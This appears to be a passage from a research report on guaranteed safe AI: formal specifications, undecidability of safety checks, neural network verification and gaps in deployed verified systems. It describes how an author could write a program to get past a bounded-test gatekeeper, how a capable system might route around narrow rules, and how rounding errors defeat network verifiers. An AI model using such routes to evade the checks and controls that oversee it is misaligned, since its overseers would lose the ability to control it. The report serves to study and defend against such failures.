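People disagree about the reason. Lenat, who died in 2023, continued to defend hand-written knowledge as a necessary foundation. Many machine learning researchers concluded that common sense doesn't reduce to a manageable set of rules and that systems have to learn it from data. Language models have acquired much of it from text, which supports the researchers' view, although nobody can audit what the models have learned the way they could audit a list of statements. The project was mostly proprietary, so outsiders could seldom test how much of the fault lay with the knowledge, the reasoning software or the whole idea.

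Cyc is stronger evidence against level 6 than against level 3. A hand-written definition of harmful advice would need much of the vocabulary about illness, money, promises and families that Cyc tried to supply, while a rule setting a minimum distance between two robots needs almost none of it.

### Letting AI supply the hard parts

Most supporters of guaranteed safe AI would let AI learn the difficult concepts from data, or let it draft specifications for people to check, rather than repeat Cyc.

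At level 4, the guarantee can be no better than the neural network whose labels it uses. Suppose a verifier proves that the chance of an outcome the network labels as a violation is at most ε. Let δ be the chance of an outcome that really is a violation but that the network labels as acceptable. Then

P(real violation) ≤ ε + δ.

If ε is one in a million and δ is one in a thousand, the bound is about one in a thousand, and a better proof can hardly improve it. The guarantee now depends on trusting the network, and a system that searches for the network's errors can raise δ.

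If a formal specification relies on a neural network, whether it fully replaces learned preferences depends on what the network learned from. A network that recognises people in images learns from factual labels, so using it doesn't bring in learned preferences. But one that recognises "harmful advice" learns from people's judgements of what is acceptable, so the specification would still rely on learned preferences being right.

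Developers could instead infer the whole specification from human choices, as a reward function. Dalrymple and colleagues list three problems with this approach. Most kinds of data, even in unlimited amounts, fit many different reward functions. The learned function can also change a great deal depending on what developers assume about how people's choices reflect their preferences, and it is usually hard to interpret. They also discuss cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which treats a person and an AI system as players in a game with a shared reward that only the person knows. The system has to keep learning from the person, which should make it open to correction. A verifier could then try to prove that the system benefits the person within the game. But the model of the game must still include an assumption about how the person's behaviour relates to their preferences, so many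 of the same problems remain.

Level 5 is more promising for replacing learned preferences. AI could propose specifications, criticise them and find cases where two drafts lead to different verdicts. If people understand and check every part of the final text, they do not need to trust the AI that wrote it, much as nobody has to trust the author of a proof that a sound checker accepts.

Lahiri (2024) points out in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* that a machine can check a program against a specification, but no algorithm can ensure that the specification matches what the user meant. The user's intention is informal, so a person has to make that comparison.

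### Measuring whether a specification matches intent

Recent work tries to make that comparison easier for ordinary software. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list. For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or dropping every number that appears more than once, which gives [1, 3, 4]. A language model typically writes code for the first meaning. A formal specification, or even one example of the expected output, would show which meaning the user intended.

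Lahiri measures a specification against examples of correct inputs and outputs. The specification is sound relative to those examples if it accepts all of them. To measure completeness, Lahiri uses a program that changes the correct outputs into wrong ones and counts how many of these the specification rejects.

One specification in his article is for a program that finds the elements two lists share. GPT-4 wrote the specification, and expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". It requires that every element of the result appear in both lists and that the result have no duplicates. For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the correct result is [2, 3].

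| Wrong result | Original specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|
| [2, 3, 4] | Rejects | Rejects |
| [2, 2, 3] | Rejects | Rejects |
| [2] | Accepts | Rejects |
| [ ] | Accepts | Rejects |

On these four mutations, the original specification scores 50% for completeness. It never requires the result to include an element that both lists share, so an empty list always satisfies it. The corrected version requires an element to be in the result if and only if it is in both lists, and still forbids duplicates. Across the full evaluation, the automated measures revealed three specifications that reviewers had mislabelled and two inconsistent specifications that contained copying errors.

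Human auditors missed a serious gap in a two-line specification, so it is hard to trust them with thousands of lines about medical advice. But a program was able to find the gap because the specification was formal, and developers have no comparably direct way to find what is missing from a reward model.

The measures depend on the quality of the examples, which someone who knows what the user wants still has to supply. A system called TiCoder is designed to get this information from the user with as few questions as possible. It generates several candidate programs, finds inputs on which they disagree, and asks whether a particular output is right. For the shared-elements task, it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, it discards the programs that keep duplicates. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgements about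 AI-written code rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder, though the study was small and used benchmark problems.

For some narrow tasks, the whole process already works. 3DGen translated the written standards for 20 network formats into formal specifications, and a verified compiler turned these into programs for reading the data. In another test, conditions written by language models caught one in eight real bugs in a set of Java projects. Lahiri doesn't claim this solves the general problem. Most of the evidence comes from self-contained functions, and he asks what a formal condition on the output of a machine learning pipeline would mean. TiCoder also depends on users recognising the right answer. They usually can for a function that finds shared elements, but the effects of advice may take years to appear, and people may never agree on whether they were good.

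### Specifying only the catastrophes

Supporters of formal methods reasonably reply that they can avoid most of these difficulties, because preventing a catastrophe may not require a definition of harm, let alone a theory of everything people value. Disputes about baselines mostly concern cases such as failing to tip or causing a minor injury that prevents a worse one. People who disagree about those cases can still agree that nobody should release a deadly virus.

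Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with machines whose dangerous uses are easy to describe. Besides DNA synthesisers and secure logins, they propose AI hardware that provably works only in a permitted place, stops after a set time, or has a remote off switch. Such specifications concern places, times and signals, so they belong at level 3. They don't need to describe the harm they prevent. A chip that shuts down at midnight stops any program it is running, even if nobody foresaw what that program would do.

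A narrow specification can also be stricter than necessary. A synthesiser could refuse every sequence that resembles a listed pathogen, including many harmless ones. This would inconvenience some researchers, but it would make proxy failure less dangerous, because the rule doesn't have to track harm closely as long as it blocks every dangerous sequence.

The reply works best when a catastrophe requires a physical step that a machine can check. It is weaker when a catastrophe could result from ordinary actions that narrow rules would each permit, such as persuading officials or making thousands of legal trades. A list of such rules is then a proxy for "no catastrophe", and a capable system whose goal the rules obstruct may find a route that the list leaves out. An off switch covers many routes at once, but someone still has to decide when to use it. Nobody has managed to formalise the kind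 of judgement this takes, although people can make the decision themselves instead of leaving it to a trained model.

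## What can be proved about programs and neural networks

Suppose a program must never open the safe, and opening the safe is a single command that a machine can recognise. Everyone agrees on what this rule means, so there is no specification gap. Even so, no verifier can determine for every program whether it obeys the rule.

### From the halting problem to a forbidden action

The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually halt or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. Suppose a program H could. Then someone could write a program D that runs H on D's own code. If H predicts that D will halt, D enters an endless loop, and if H predicts that D will run forever, D halts, so H is wrong about D either way.

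Now take any program M that doesn't touch the safe, and any input w, and write a new program:

run M on w; if M finishes, open the safe.

The new program opens the safe if and only if M halts on w. A verifier that could tell, for every program, whether it ever opens the safe would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such verifier can exist. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this kind of argument to AI systems that might harm people. Rice's theorem extends the impossibility result to every property of what programs compute, provided some programs have the property and others lack it.

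The difficulty arises even with short, simple programs. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture says that there is no such number. Nobody has found one below 4 × 10¹⁸, but the conjecture remains unproved, so nobody can currently certify that the program will never open the safe.

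### What evidence can confirm

A verifier might still be useful if it sometimes failed to reach a verdict. Pérez-Acle imagines a gatekeeper that can read a program's code and run it with no time limit, but must support every verdict with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. A category of programs is "confirmable" if some procedure eventually confirms every program in it and never confirms one outside it. The procedure may run forever on programs outside the category.

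The paper applies this test to three rules. The first forbids a particular action. The second, confidentiality, requires the program to publish the same sequence of values whichever of two secrets it holds. The third requires that every request eventually get an answer.

| Rule | Can a procedure confirm every violation? | Can a procedure confirm every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform the forbidden action | Yes | No |
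| Publish the same values whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Any of these, judged only on the first T steps | Yes | Yes |

The gatekeeper can confirm that a program violates the ban by running it until it opens the safe. If another procedure could confirm that a program complies, for every program that does, the gatekeeper could run both procedures side by side until one succeeded. Together they would decide, for every program, whether it ever opens the safe, which is impossible.

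Some leaks are easy to confirm, such as when a program publishes the secret itself. Others are harder. For example, a program might publish "0" immediately if the secret is 0, but if the secret is 1, first run M on w and publish "0" only if M finishes. If M finishes, the program doesn't leak the secret, because it publishes "0" either way and Pérez-Acle's observer ignores timing. If M never finishes, the program does leak the secret, because it publishes nothing when the secret is 1. An observer who has waited a million steps without seeing a value can't rule out that the program is just slow and will still publish "0".

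It is also hard to check, by watching a program, that it will answer every request. As with the red light, an answer may still come however long we have waited, and a program that has answered a thousand requests may still ignore the next one.

Pérez-Acle proves a general version of these results. Evidence can confirm that a program follows a rule about visible behaviour only if some finite record of that behaviour guarantees compliance whatever the program does next, and a machine must be able to list the records that do so. A rule that requires a program to publish a signed statement before acting can meet these conditions, but rules that say something must never happen, or must always eventually happen, can't. The monitors that Schneider analysed avoid the problem by stopping a forbidden action when the program attempts it, so they don't need to predict the attempt.

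If a program may run for only T steps, the gatekeeper can run it in isolation for T steps and see whether it opens the safe. But a checker that is always right cannot be much faster than this on every program. Someone can write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, opens the safe if the checker approves, and otherwise does nothing. A checker that answers well before the limit will be wrong about this program. Pérez-Acle built such programs for eight checkers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps, and only the checker that simulated the entire run was right about the program built against it.

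Real computers have finite memory, so checking every possible state would settle these questions in principle. But Pérez-Acle shows that any always-correct checker needs a similar amount of computation for some programs. For machines with m bits of memory, its worst-case number of steps grows in proportion to 2ᵐ.

### Random programs and hostile programs

These are worst-case results, so they don't measure how often the problem arises. To find out, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of between 4 and 24 instructions and tested each for a fixed number of steps. Only 1.6% were unsafe, and tests of 128 steps or more missed no violations. Shorter tests missed more violations as programs grew longer. Among unsafe programs with 24 instructions, an 8-step test missed 30.2%, a 16-step test 2.9% and a 32-step test 0.2%.

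The counts exclude programs whose status no method could settle, and a few of those might break the rule very late. More importantly, an attacker wouldn't choose a program at random. Anyone who knew the test lasted 128 steps could write a program that opens the safe at step 129. The simulations therefore support testing as a defence against accidents in programs like these, while the theorem matters most when the program's author wants to get past the gatekeeper.

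Even with 4,096 steps, the confidentiality test wrongly rejected up to 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on their length. Every wrongly rejected program published the same endless sequence for both secrets, but faster for one than for the other, so one output was longer whenever the test stopped.

Another theorem shows that a reliable gatekeeper must turn away some safe programs. For any reliable set of rules whose checking program is n bits long, there is a safe program of about n bits that the rules can't certify. This program searches for a certificate of its own safety under those rules and opens the safe if it finds one. Reliable rules can never provide that certificate, so the program searches forever and does no harm. This particular program is useless, but the rules must also fail to certify infinitely many other safe programs, and the theorem doesn't establish how many of those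 would be useful.

### Lists that leave out some safe programs

A gatekeeper doesn't have to judge every program correctly to be useful. Let P be the set of all safe programs, and O the programs that the gatekeeper must admit because people need them. It is enough to find a set A that a machine can check, with

O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

The list A contains every program people need and no unsafe ones. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can admit every needed program and reject every unsafe one exactly when a program can always decide membership in some such list. This is impossible if people insist on admitting every safe program, because the set of needed programs O then equals the set of safe programs P, and no program can always decide membership in P. If people need only programs that load a number and return it, deciding membership is trivial.

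Operating systems already use such lists. The eBPF verifier admits an extension to the kernel, the core of the operating system, only if it can prove the extension safe. It also rejects some safe extensions, which programmers then have to rewrite in a form it accepts.

A crude list can exclude many safe machines. Pérez-Acle also examined every machine in a simple family with three to five states. The simplest list for the ban admits only machines that don't contain the forbidden action. It admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3% of those with five, though a cleverer list would admit more.

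Undecidability is therefore a weak objection to guaranteed safe AI. Supporters of the approach would reject any program that came without a valid proof, so they don't need to judge every program correctly. Whether this works depends on how many useful programs have proofs that someone can find.

### Systems designed to be checked

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI systems so that these questions become decidable. Developers would start with a few components that provably have the desired property and combine them only in ways that provably preserve it. This method allows for infinitely many systems with the property, even though no method can determine whether an arbitrary system has it.

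An ordinary neural network always halts, because it has a finite number of layers and each layer does a fixed amount of arithmetic. If its input is L bits long, a computer could in principle check the output for all 2ᴸ inputs. But a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with eight bits per pixel, has 6,272 bits, which gives about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images. Melo and colleagues accept that checking them all is intractable.

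Melo and colleagues suggest filtering the outputs instead. A "judge" function checks each output, and if it rejects one, the system returns a default output that the judge is known to accept. This makes the proof easy, because the judge accepts every output the system returns. This is a deterministic executor if the judge is a fixed program, and it has the same weakness as the executors discussed earlier. They say the main practical difficulty is defining the judge.

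Agents complicate the guarantee. A language model stops after a maximum number of tokens, but an agent program can call it again and again without end. The judge may also approve each answer separately without ever assessing the whole sequence. Melo and colleagues would add a global counter that forces the agent to stop after a set number of steps. They also describe giving the system a utility function

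U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t),

where R is the reward for reaching a state s and C is a cost that grows with time until it exceeds any possible reward. The counter is more convincing, because it stops the agent whatever the agent is trying to do. The cost stops the agent only if it really is maximising U, and whether a trained system pursues the objective its developers gave it is the question that the proposal was meant to answer.

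Melo and colleagues also say that halting doesn't make a system aligned. It only means that a computer could in principle decide whether the system is aligned, provided someone has defined the judge.

### What "safe" and "general" mean in the impossibility claims

Some recent papers nevertheless claim that a general AI system can't be verifiably safe. How much these claims matter depends on what "verifiably" and "safe" mean in each paper.

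Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* that no system can be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) at once. They call a system safe if it never gives a false answer, though it may decline to answer, and trusted if people assume it is safe. To count as an AGI, a system must be able to solve every instance of a task that a person can provably solve.

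The proof resembles Turing's. Let A be a system that outputs whether programs always halt. Someone writes a program that runs A on the program's own code, loops forever if A outputs that it halts, and otherwise stops immediately. If A never gives a false answer, it can't output that this program halts, because the program would then loop forever. The program therefore halts. People who trust A can follow this reasoning to prove that the program halts, which A can't correctly output, so A isn't an AGI by this definition. The full proof also covers systems that use randomness or might run forever.

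This sense of "safe" has little to do with harm. A system that accurately explained how to make a nerve agent would count as safe, and so would one that answered "don't know" to everything. The definition of AGI is also very demanding, because failing on one specially constructed program disqualifies a system that surpasses people at everything else. People fail on similar questions. If Alice has to answer yes or no to "Will Alice answer no?", she can't answer truthfully, although anyone listening can give the right answer afterwards.

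The person's advantage also comes from being allowed to assume that A is accurate. A could reach the same conclusion in the form "if I am accurate, this program halts", but the task doesn't allow conditional answers. In the version published in 2026, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan replaced "safe" with "accurate" and "AGI" with "human-level reasoning", which fits the theorem better. They acknowledge in both versions that looser definitions might allow all three properties at once and still be useful.

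*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) uses "safe" more broadly, to stand for any condition on a system's outputs that some programs meet and others don't. The paper defines a general system as one that can carry out any computation and keep rewriting itself without limit. A system that outperformed people at every job would therefore count as narrow once it stopped changing its own behaviour.

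The paper replies to Melo and colleagues. It grants that a verifier can in principle check one fixed, finite system, although the check may take far too long. But it proves that no algorithm can tell, for every self-modifying system, whether a safety property will still hold after the next modification. The paper also argues that using a second AI system as a supervisor doesn't help, because a supervisor able to audit a general system would have to be general too, and would need its own supervisor.

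The theorem doesn't rule out a gate that admits only modifications with a valid proof. Such a gate would block some safe modifications, just as the eBPF verifier blocks some safe extensions, and it would work only if the system couldn't modify the proof checker. Gumbau Mezquita lists proof-carrying code among the methods that gain safety by giving something up, so the disagreement is partly over what to call the result. A system that improves itself only in provable steps isn't "general" in this paper's sense. It might still be capable enough for anything people want, but nobody knows how much the restriction would limit it.

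### A neural network with two units

A particular neural network with a fixed number of layers always halts, so none of these theorems rules out verifying it. The obstacle is the amount of computing that verification requires.

Many networks are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so relu(z) = max(0, z). Consider a network with two of them:

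f(x₁, x₂) = relu(x₁ − x₂) + relu(x₂ − x₁),

where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the specification says that the output never exceeds 1.5. Testing can't prove this, because there are infinitely many inputs.

The simplest method, interval bounds, computes the range of each quantity in turn. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first unit's output lies between 0 and 1, as does the second's. Adding the two ranges gives an upper bound of 2 on the network's output, which is correct but too loose to prove the specification. The method doesn't account for the units' dependence on the same two inputs, which prevents them from both outputting 1 at once.

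We can recover this fact by splitting the inputs into two cases. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second unit outputs 0 and the total is x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ < x₂, the first unit outputs 0 and the total is x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. These cases cover every input, so the output never exceeds 1 and the specification holds. The inputs 1 and 0 give exactly 1, so no smaller upper bound is possible.

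In larger networks, each unit is either on (passing its input through) or off (outputting zero). Once a verifier has fixed which units are on, the rest of the problem is linear and easy to solve. But each extra unit can double the number of on-off combinations, so ten units have up to 1,024 and 300 have up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Verifiers are designed to avoid most of these cases. If x₁ lies between 0.6 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 0.4, then x₁ − x₂ is always positive, so the first unit is always on, the second is always off, and neither has to be split into cases. This is one reason verification is easier for small ranges of inputs.

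Better bounds help too. For z between −1 and 1, relu(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Using this line for both units gives

f(x₁, x₂) ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1.

The terms in x₁ and x₂ cancel, which proves the exact bound without splitting. In deep networks, the gap between the lines and the true values tends to grow from layer to layer, so the best verifiers combine linear bounds with splitting. They compute a bound, divide the problem if the bound is too loose, and drop each part once they have proved it.

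These techniques can't be fast on every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that turns 3-SAT logic puzzles into networks with one layer of ReLUs. Each network can produce a certain output only if its puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on all such networks could also solve all such puzzles quickly, which no known method can do.

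### From aircraft to image classifiers

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, an early success in verifying neural networks. It extended a standard method for linear problems to networks with ReLUs, and split a unit into cases only when necessary. They tested it on 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid colliding with another aircraft. Each network has 300 units and about 13,000 parameters. It takes five numbers describing the two aircraft and scores five possible pieces of advice, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. One property they checked was that the network doesn't advise that there is no conflict when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

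The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition still uses the same networks as a benchmark, with 186 checks on them and 116 seconds allowed for each. The whole competition had 3,618 checks on 553 networks.

| Networks in the 2026 competition | Parameters | What the verifier has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Every point in a region of numerical sentence codes gets the same label |
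| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice meets certain conditions in a given range of situations |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changing each colour value in a small photograph by at most 1/255 of its range doesn't change the label |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Changing anything from one pixel to the whole image, within limits, doesn't change the label |

Parameter counts are a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Even in a network as large as VGG-16, changing one pixel may affect few units, while transformers, the type of network behind language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. The benchmark therefore uses vision transformers with only two or three layers and replaces one of their standard operations. These models classify only about 60% of ordinary test photographs correctly, even with just ten classes.

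Training a network to be easy to verify helps, but verification can still take a lot of computing time. Ladner and colleagues report on six image classifiers trained this way. On one set of small photographs, the best of them classified 85.4% of ordinary test images correctly. For 60.3% of the images, a verifier could also prove that no permitted change to the image would lead to a wrong label. The verifier ran out of time on another 14.3%, even with 1,000 seconds for each image. A narrower network was slightly less accurate, at 83.5%, but the verifier could certify 66.0% of the images.

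A verifier is itself a program that may contain bugs. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong result and gives only 10 for a right one, and the organisers know the answers to some benchmarks in advance. Vibecheck, which came second, was largely the work of an AI system. Its developers built it over two months with Claude Code, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes AI will make verification less work. But a good score doesn't prove that a verifier is correct. Unless the verifier produces a certificate that a simpler program can check, it is part of the trusted base.

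Most of the competition also concerns what a network does in a single step. A proof that an ACAS Xu network gives sensible advice in one situation doesn't prove that two aircraft following its advice will miss each other. Sasaki (2026), reporting on a related competition, distinguishes such "open-loop" properties from "closed-loop" ones, which concern how a physical system behaves over time when a network controls it. That competition had four tools and 12 benchmarks. Closed-loop proofs are closer to what people want from a controller, but they also need a model of the system it controls.

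### Proofs about small transformers

Researchers have also proved facts about transformers that process sequences of symbols. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to find the largest of K numbers. The max program at the start of the report does a similar task, and its correctness took a few lines to prove. For the transformers, the researchers proved a weaker result, that the model's accuracy is at least a certain percentage.

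One way to prove this is to try every input. With 64 possible numbers and K = 4, a computer can try all of the sequences, of which there are about 17 million. With K = 20, there are about 10³⁶ sequences, too many for a computer to try.

Gross and colleagues shorten the proof by using an explanation of how the network works. For example, the explanation might be that the network attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. The proof can then calculate how strongly the network favours larger numbers, and how much the remaining numbers could interfere in the worst case, instead of examining every sequence. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method as a program that takes the network's weights and an explanation, and returns a guaranteed lower bound on accuracy. The bound is true even if the explanation is wrong, though it will then be poor.

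Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of constructing such proofs on models from 151 training runs. More accurate explanations gave tighter bounds, and shorter proofs seemed to require a better understanding of the network. The main obstacle was what they call "compounding structureless errors". An explanation never describes the weights perfectly, and the proof has to assume that whatever the explanation leaves out does as much damage as possible. Many of these small errors would cancel out, but a proof that can't show this has to add them up, and in a larger network the total may leave no useful bound.

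### The distance to frontier models

Developers of the leading closed models rarely publish their sizes. But DeepSeek-V3, an open model released in December 2024, already had 671 billion parameters, nearly 5,000 times as many as VGG-16 and almost nine million times as many as the larger of the competition's vision transformers. The model runs once for every token it writes, and each token becomes part of the next input. A proof about a 1,000-token answer would have to account for the effects of each token choice across up to a thousand runs.

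Faster verifiers and more computing power might eventually reduce the gap in size, but the properties to be proved also differ. In the image benchmarks, the verifier starts with a photograph whose correct label people already know and checks whether small changes to it could alter the network's answer. The rule "never help anyone make a biological weapon" has no similar starting point. Two requests for the same dangerous information may have no words in common, and adding the word "not" can reverse a request's meaning.

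The sentence classifiers in the competition come closest to this problem. One is meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which define a point. The benchmark's designers rewrite a sentence in several ways, find the smallest box that contains the resulting points, and use a verifier to try to prove that the classifier labels every point in the box correctly. The proof covers only the classifier, which has 128 hidden units. Nothing guarantees that the language model will place a new wording of the same question inside the box.

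Proofs about the code around a frontier model are much more practical. For example, engineers could verify the payment executor described earlier without analysing the model whose payments it checks.

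## Whether proofs hold in deployed systems

Engineers have run verified programs on real machines for more than fifteen years, long enough to see what goes wrong. The main problem is the deployment gap, the difference between how a system behaves in its model or simulator and how it behaves in use. A proof can't measure this gap because it covers only the model.

### The seL4 kernel

seL4 is a microkernel, a very small core of an operating system. It has full control of the hardware and does little except keep other programs apart and let them communicate in permitted ways. A payment executor needs this separation, because an agent that could write to the executor's memory could change its rules.

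In 2009, developers of the seL4 kernel finished a proof that its C code does only what a formal specification allows. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, the proof was 200,000 lines long and covered 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C. The whole project, including design and new tools, took about 25 person-years. Gernot Heiser, one of the developers, thinks people often misquote such figures. In *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), on his blog microkerneldude, he counts 165,000 hand-written lines and 11 person-years for the verification itself. He also cites a finding that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement it proves, so a specification twice as long needs about four times as much proof.

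Testing and student projects had found 16 bugs in the C code, and the verification found another 144. The developers have since added proofs about the machine code and about security, though not for every type of processor. The security proofs show that a correctly configured kernel stops programs from reading or changing data without permission. *The seL4 Microkernel* (Heiser, 2025) reports that the proofs total well over a million lines and that the developers update them whenever a change to the code breaks one.

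seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports that nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code since 2009. The foundation promotes seL4, so it isn't a neutral judge, but the code and proofs are public and anyone who found such a defect could embarrass it. Over the same period, small defects appeared in every class of unverified code in the kernel, and in unverified versions such as the one for multicore processors. This is a useful comparison, because much the same people wrote both kinds of code. It isn't a perfect one, since the unverified parts include some of the hardest code to get right.

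seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proofs take for granted. On ARM processors, this includes about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code. It also includes 1,200 lines that start the kernel, the correct handling of the processor's caches, and the hardware itself. Another assumption concerns devices that write directly to memory, as many network cards do. If such a device misbehaves, it can overwrite the kernel, and the proof will have nothing to say about what happens next.

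The best-known gap involves timing. Suppose two programs share a cache, a small fast memory inside the processor. One handles a secret and, depending on the secret's value, pushes some of the other program's data out of the cache. The second program then times its own reads. A slow read means its data was pushed out, which reveals something about the secret even though the first program never sent a message. The Spectre attacks, disclosed in 2018, extract data through timing channels of this kind.

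seL4's confidentiality proof remained valid throughout, because it covers only leaks through stored data. As *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) explains, the verification has no concept of time, so it can't make any claim about timing. *Time Protection* (2018) describes changes to seL4 that are meant to close these channels, and Buckley (2023), in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, works out a formal account of them that could connect to the existing proofs. In 2025, Heiser still called leakage through timing a major unsolved research problem.

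### A compiler under random testing

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that its machine code behaves as the source program requires. Yang and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested it alongside ordinary compilers. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs, compiles each with several compilers and compares the results. If two results differ, at least one compiler is wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without any warning.

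That included CompCert at first. One test used the expression

−1 <= (1 && x).

The part in brackets is either 0 or 1, so the comparison is always true. CompCert treated −1 as an unsigned number, which turns it into a very large positive one, and so evaluated the comparison as false. This bug and five similar ones were in a part of CompCert that the proof didn't cover, the front end, which first reads the program. In another case, CompCert put −44,432 in a field that holds nothing below −32,768. The formal description of the processor had left out this limit. The assembler, a separate program, detected the error.

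Partly in response to these reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to more of the front end. The researchers then spent about six years of processor time testing the version under development in early 2011 and found no program that it compiled wrongly. This is some of the best evidence that proofs work in practice, because the same tool had found such errors in every other compiler they tested.

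### Attacks on a helicopter

From 2012 to 2017, the US defence research agency DARPA tested these methods against hired attackers, or red teams, in a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). At the start, a red team could easily take over one of the programme's vehicles, Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. Engineers then rebuilt parts of its software on seL4. The attackers got another six weeks, starting from inside the part that ran the camera, but couldn't reach the flight controls.

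In February 2017, the helicopter flew with a safety pilot on board while malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect the flight.

The proofs showed that the kernel keeps programs apart, so a compromised camera program can't interfere with the others. They didn't show that the helicopter would fly safely or that the camera software was secure, and the camera software was in fact insecure. They also couldn't have protected the helicopter against false satellite-navigation signals, which would have reached the flight software through a permitted channel. The engineers had also made other improvements, including using programming languages that rule out common memory errors, so the trial can't show how much of the protection came from the proofs. Still, HACMS tested something close to an AI executor's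 task, which is to contain a component that an attacker already controls.

### Faults where verified code meets the world

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca and colleagues (2017) report 16 bugs in three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each system stores copies of data on several computers and is designed to keep them consistent when messages are lost or machines crash. Some of the bugs crashed servers or gave users wrong results.

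| Where the bugs were | Number |
|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the verified part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 |
| Specifications | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |
| The verified protocols themselves | 0 |

In one system, for example, the proof assumed that the network never delivers a message twice, but the connecting code used a network protocol that sometimes does. The faults in the tools were arguably more worrying, because they could lead a developer to believe that an incorrect program had passed verification. All three were research systems, so the number of faults may not be typical of commercial software.

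The payment executor could fail in the same way. Suppose engineers prove that it never approves an amount above 2,000, and everyone assumes the amount is in pounds. If the code that sends payments to the bank lets the agent choose the currency, the agent can pay 2,000 Kuwaiti dinars, which is worth more than twice as much, even though the proof is still correct.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes AI coding agents that wrote security software together with proofs that it met its specifications. One program implemented FrodoKEM, a method for agreeing on a secret key, designed to resist quantum computers. The program packed two bits of the message into each number, which is right for the smallest version of FrodoKEM but wrong for the larger ones. The specification contained the same mistake, so every proof succeeded. The program also passed the standard tests for the smallest version.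 Only the tests for the larger versions exposed the error, which the proofs alone would have missed. Nobody had deployed the program.

Hardware bugs can invalidate proofs about software. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (2025) examines a processor designed for secure systems, with built-in checks on which memory a program may use. The verification found around 30 bugs, some of which an attacker could have exploited. One affected the bounds check on every memory read and write, which a proof about software for this processor would have assumed worked. Since formal verification found these bugs, the case supports extending proofs to hardware at least as much as it counts against trusting proofs about software.

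*Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (2026) builds a formal model of a payment system and finds seven gaps. In the most serious, a staff member cancels a payment while the request to charge the customer is still on its way, and the system confirms the cancellation even though the charge goes through. The researchers reproduced this with the unmodified code, but only against a simulation of the payment company's service. After a later experiment on the company's real test service, they had to reclassify one of the other gaps. Their model assumed how the company's service behaves, and they could test that assumption only on the company's own system.

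### Rounding errors in verified networks

The proofs about neural networks in the previous section used exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) shows that an attacker can use this difference. Jia and Rinard studied networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs, and a verifier that proves no small change to an image can alter the label the network gives it.

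"Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error" describes a way to find images for which a verifier's guarantee fails. The method adjusts an image's brightness until the verifier barely certifies it, so the winning label's score leads by almost nothing under the worst permitted change. It then searches the permitted changes for one where rounding error changes the label. This search found images that the network mislabelled even though the verifier had ruled this out. The paper also constructs networks for which another kind of verifier gives wrong results.

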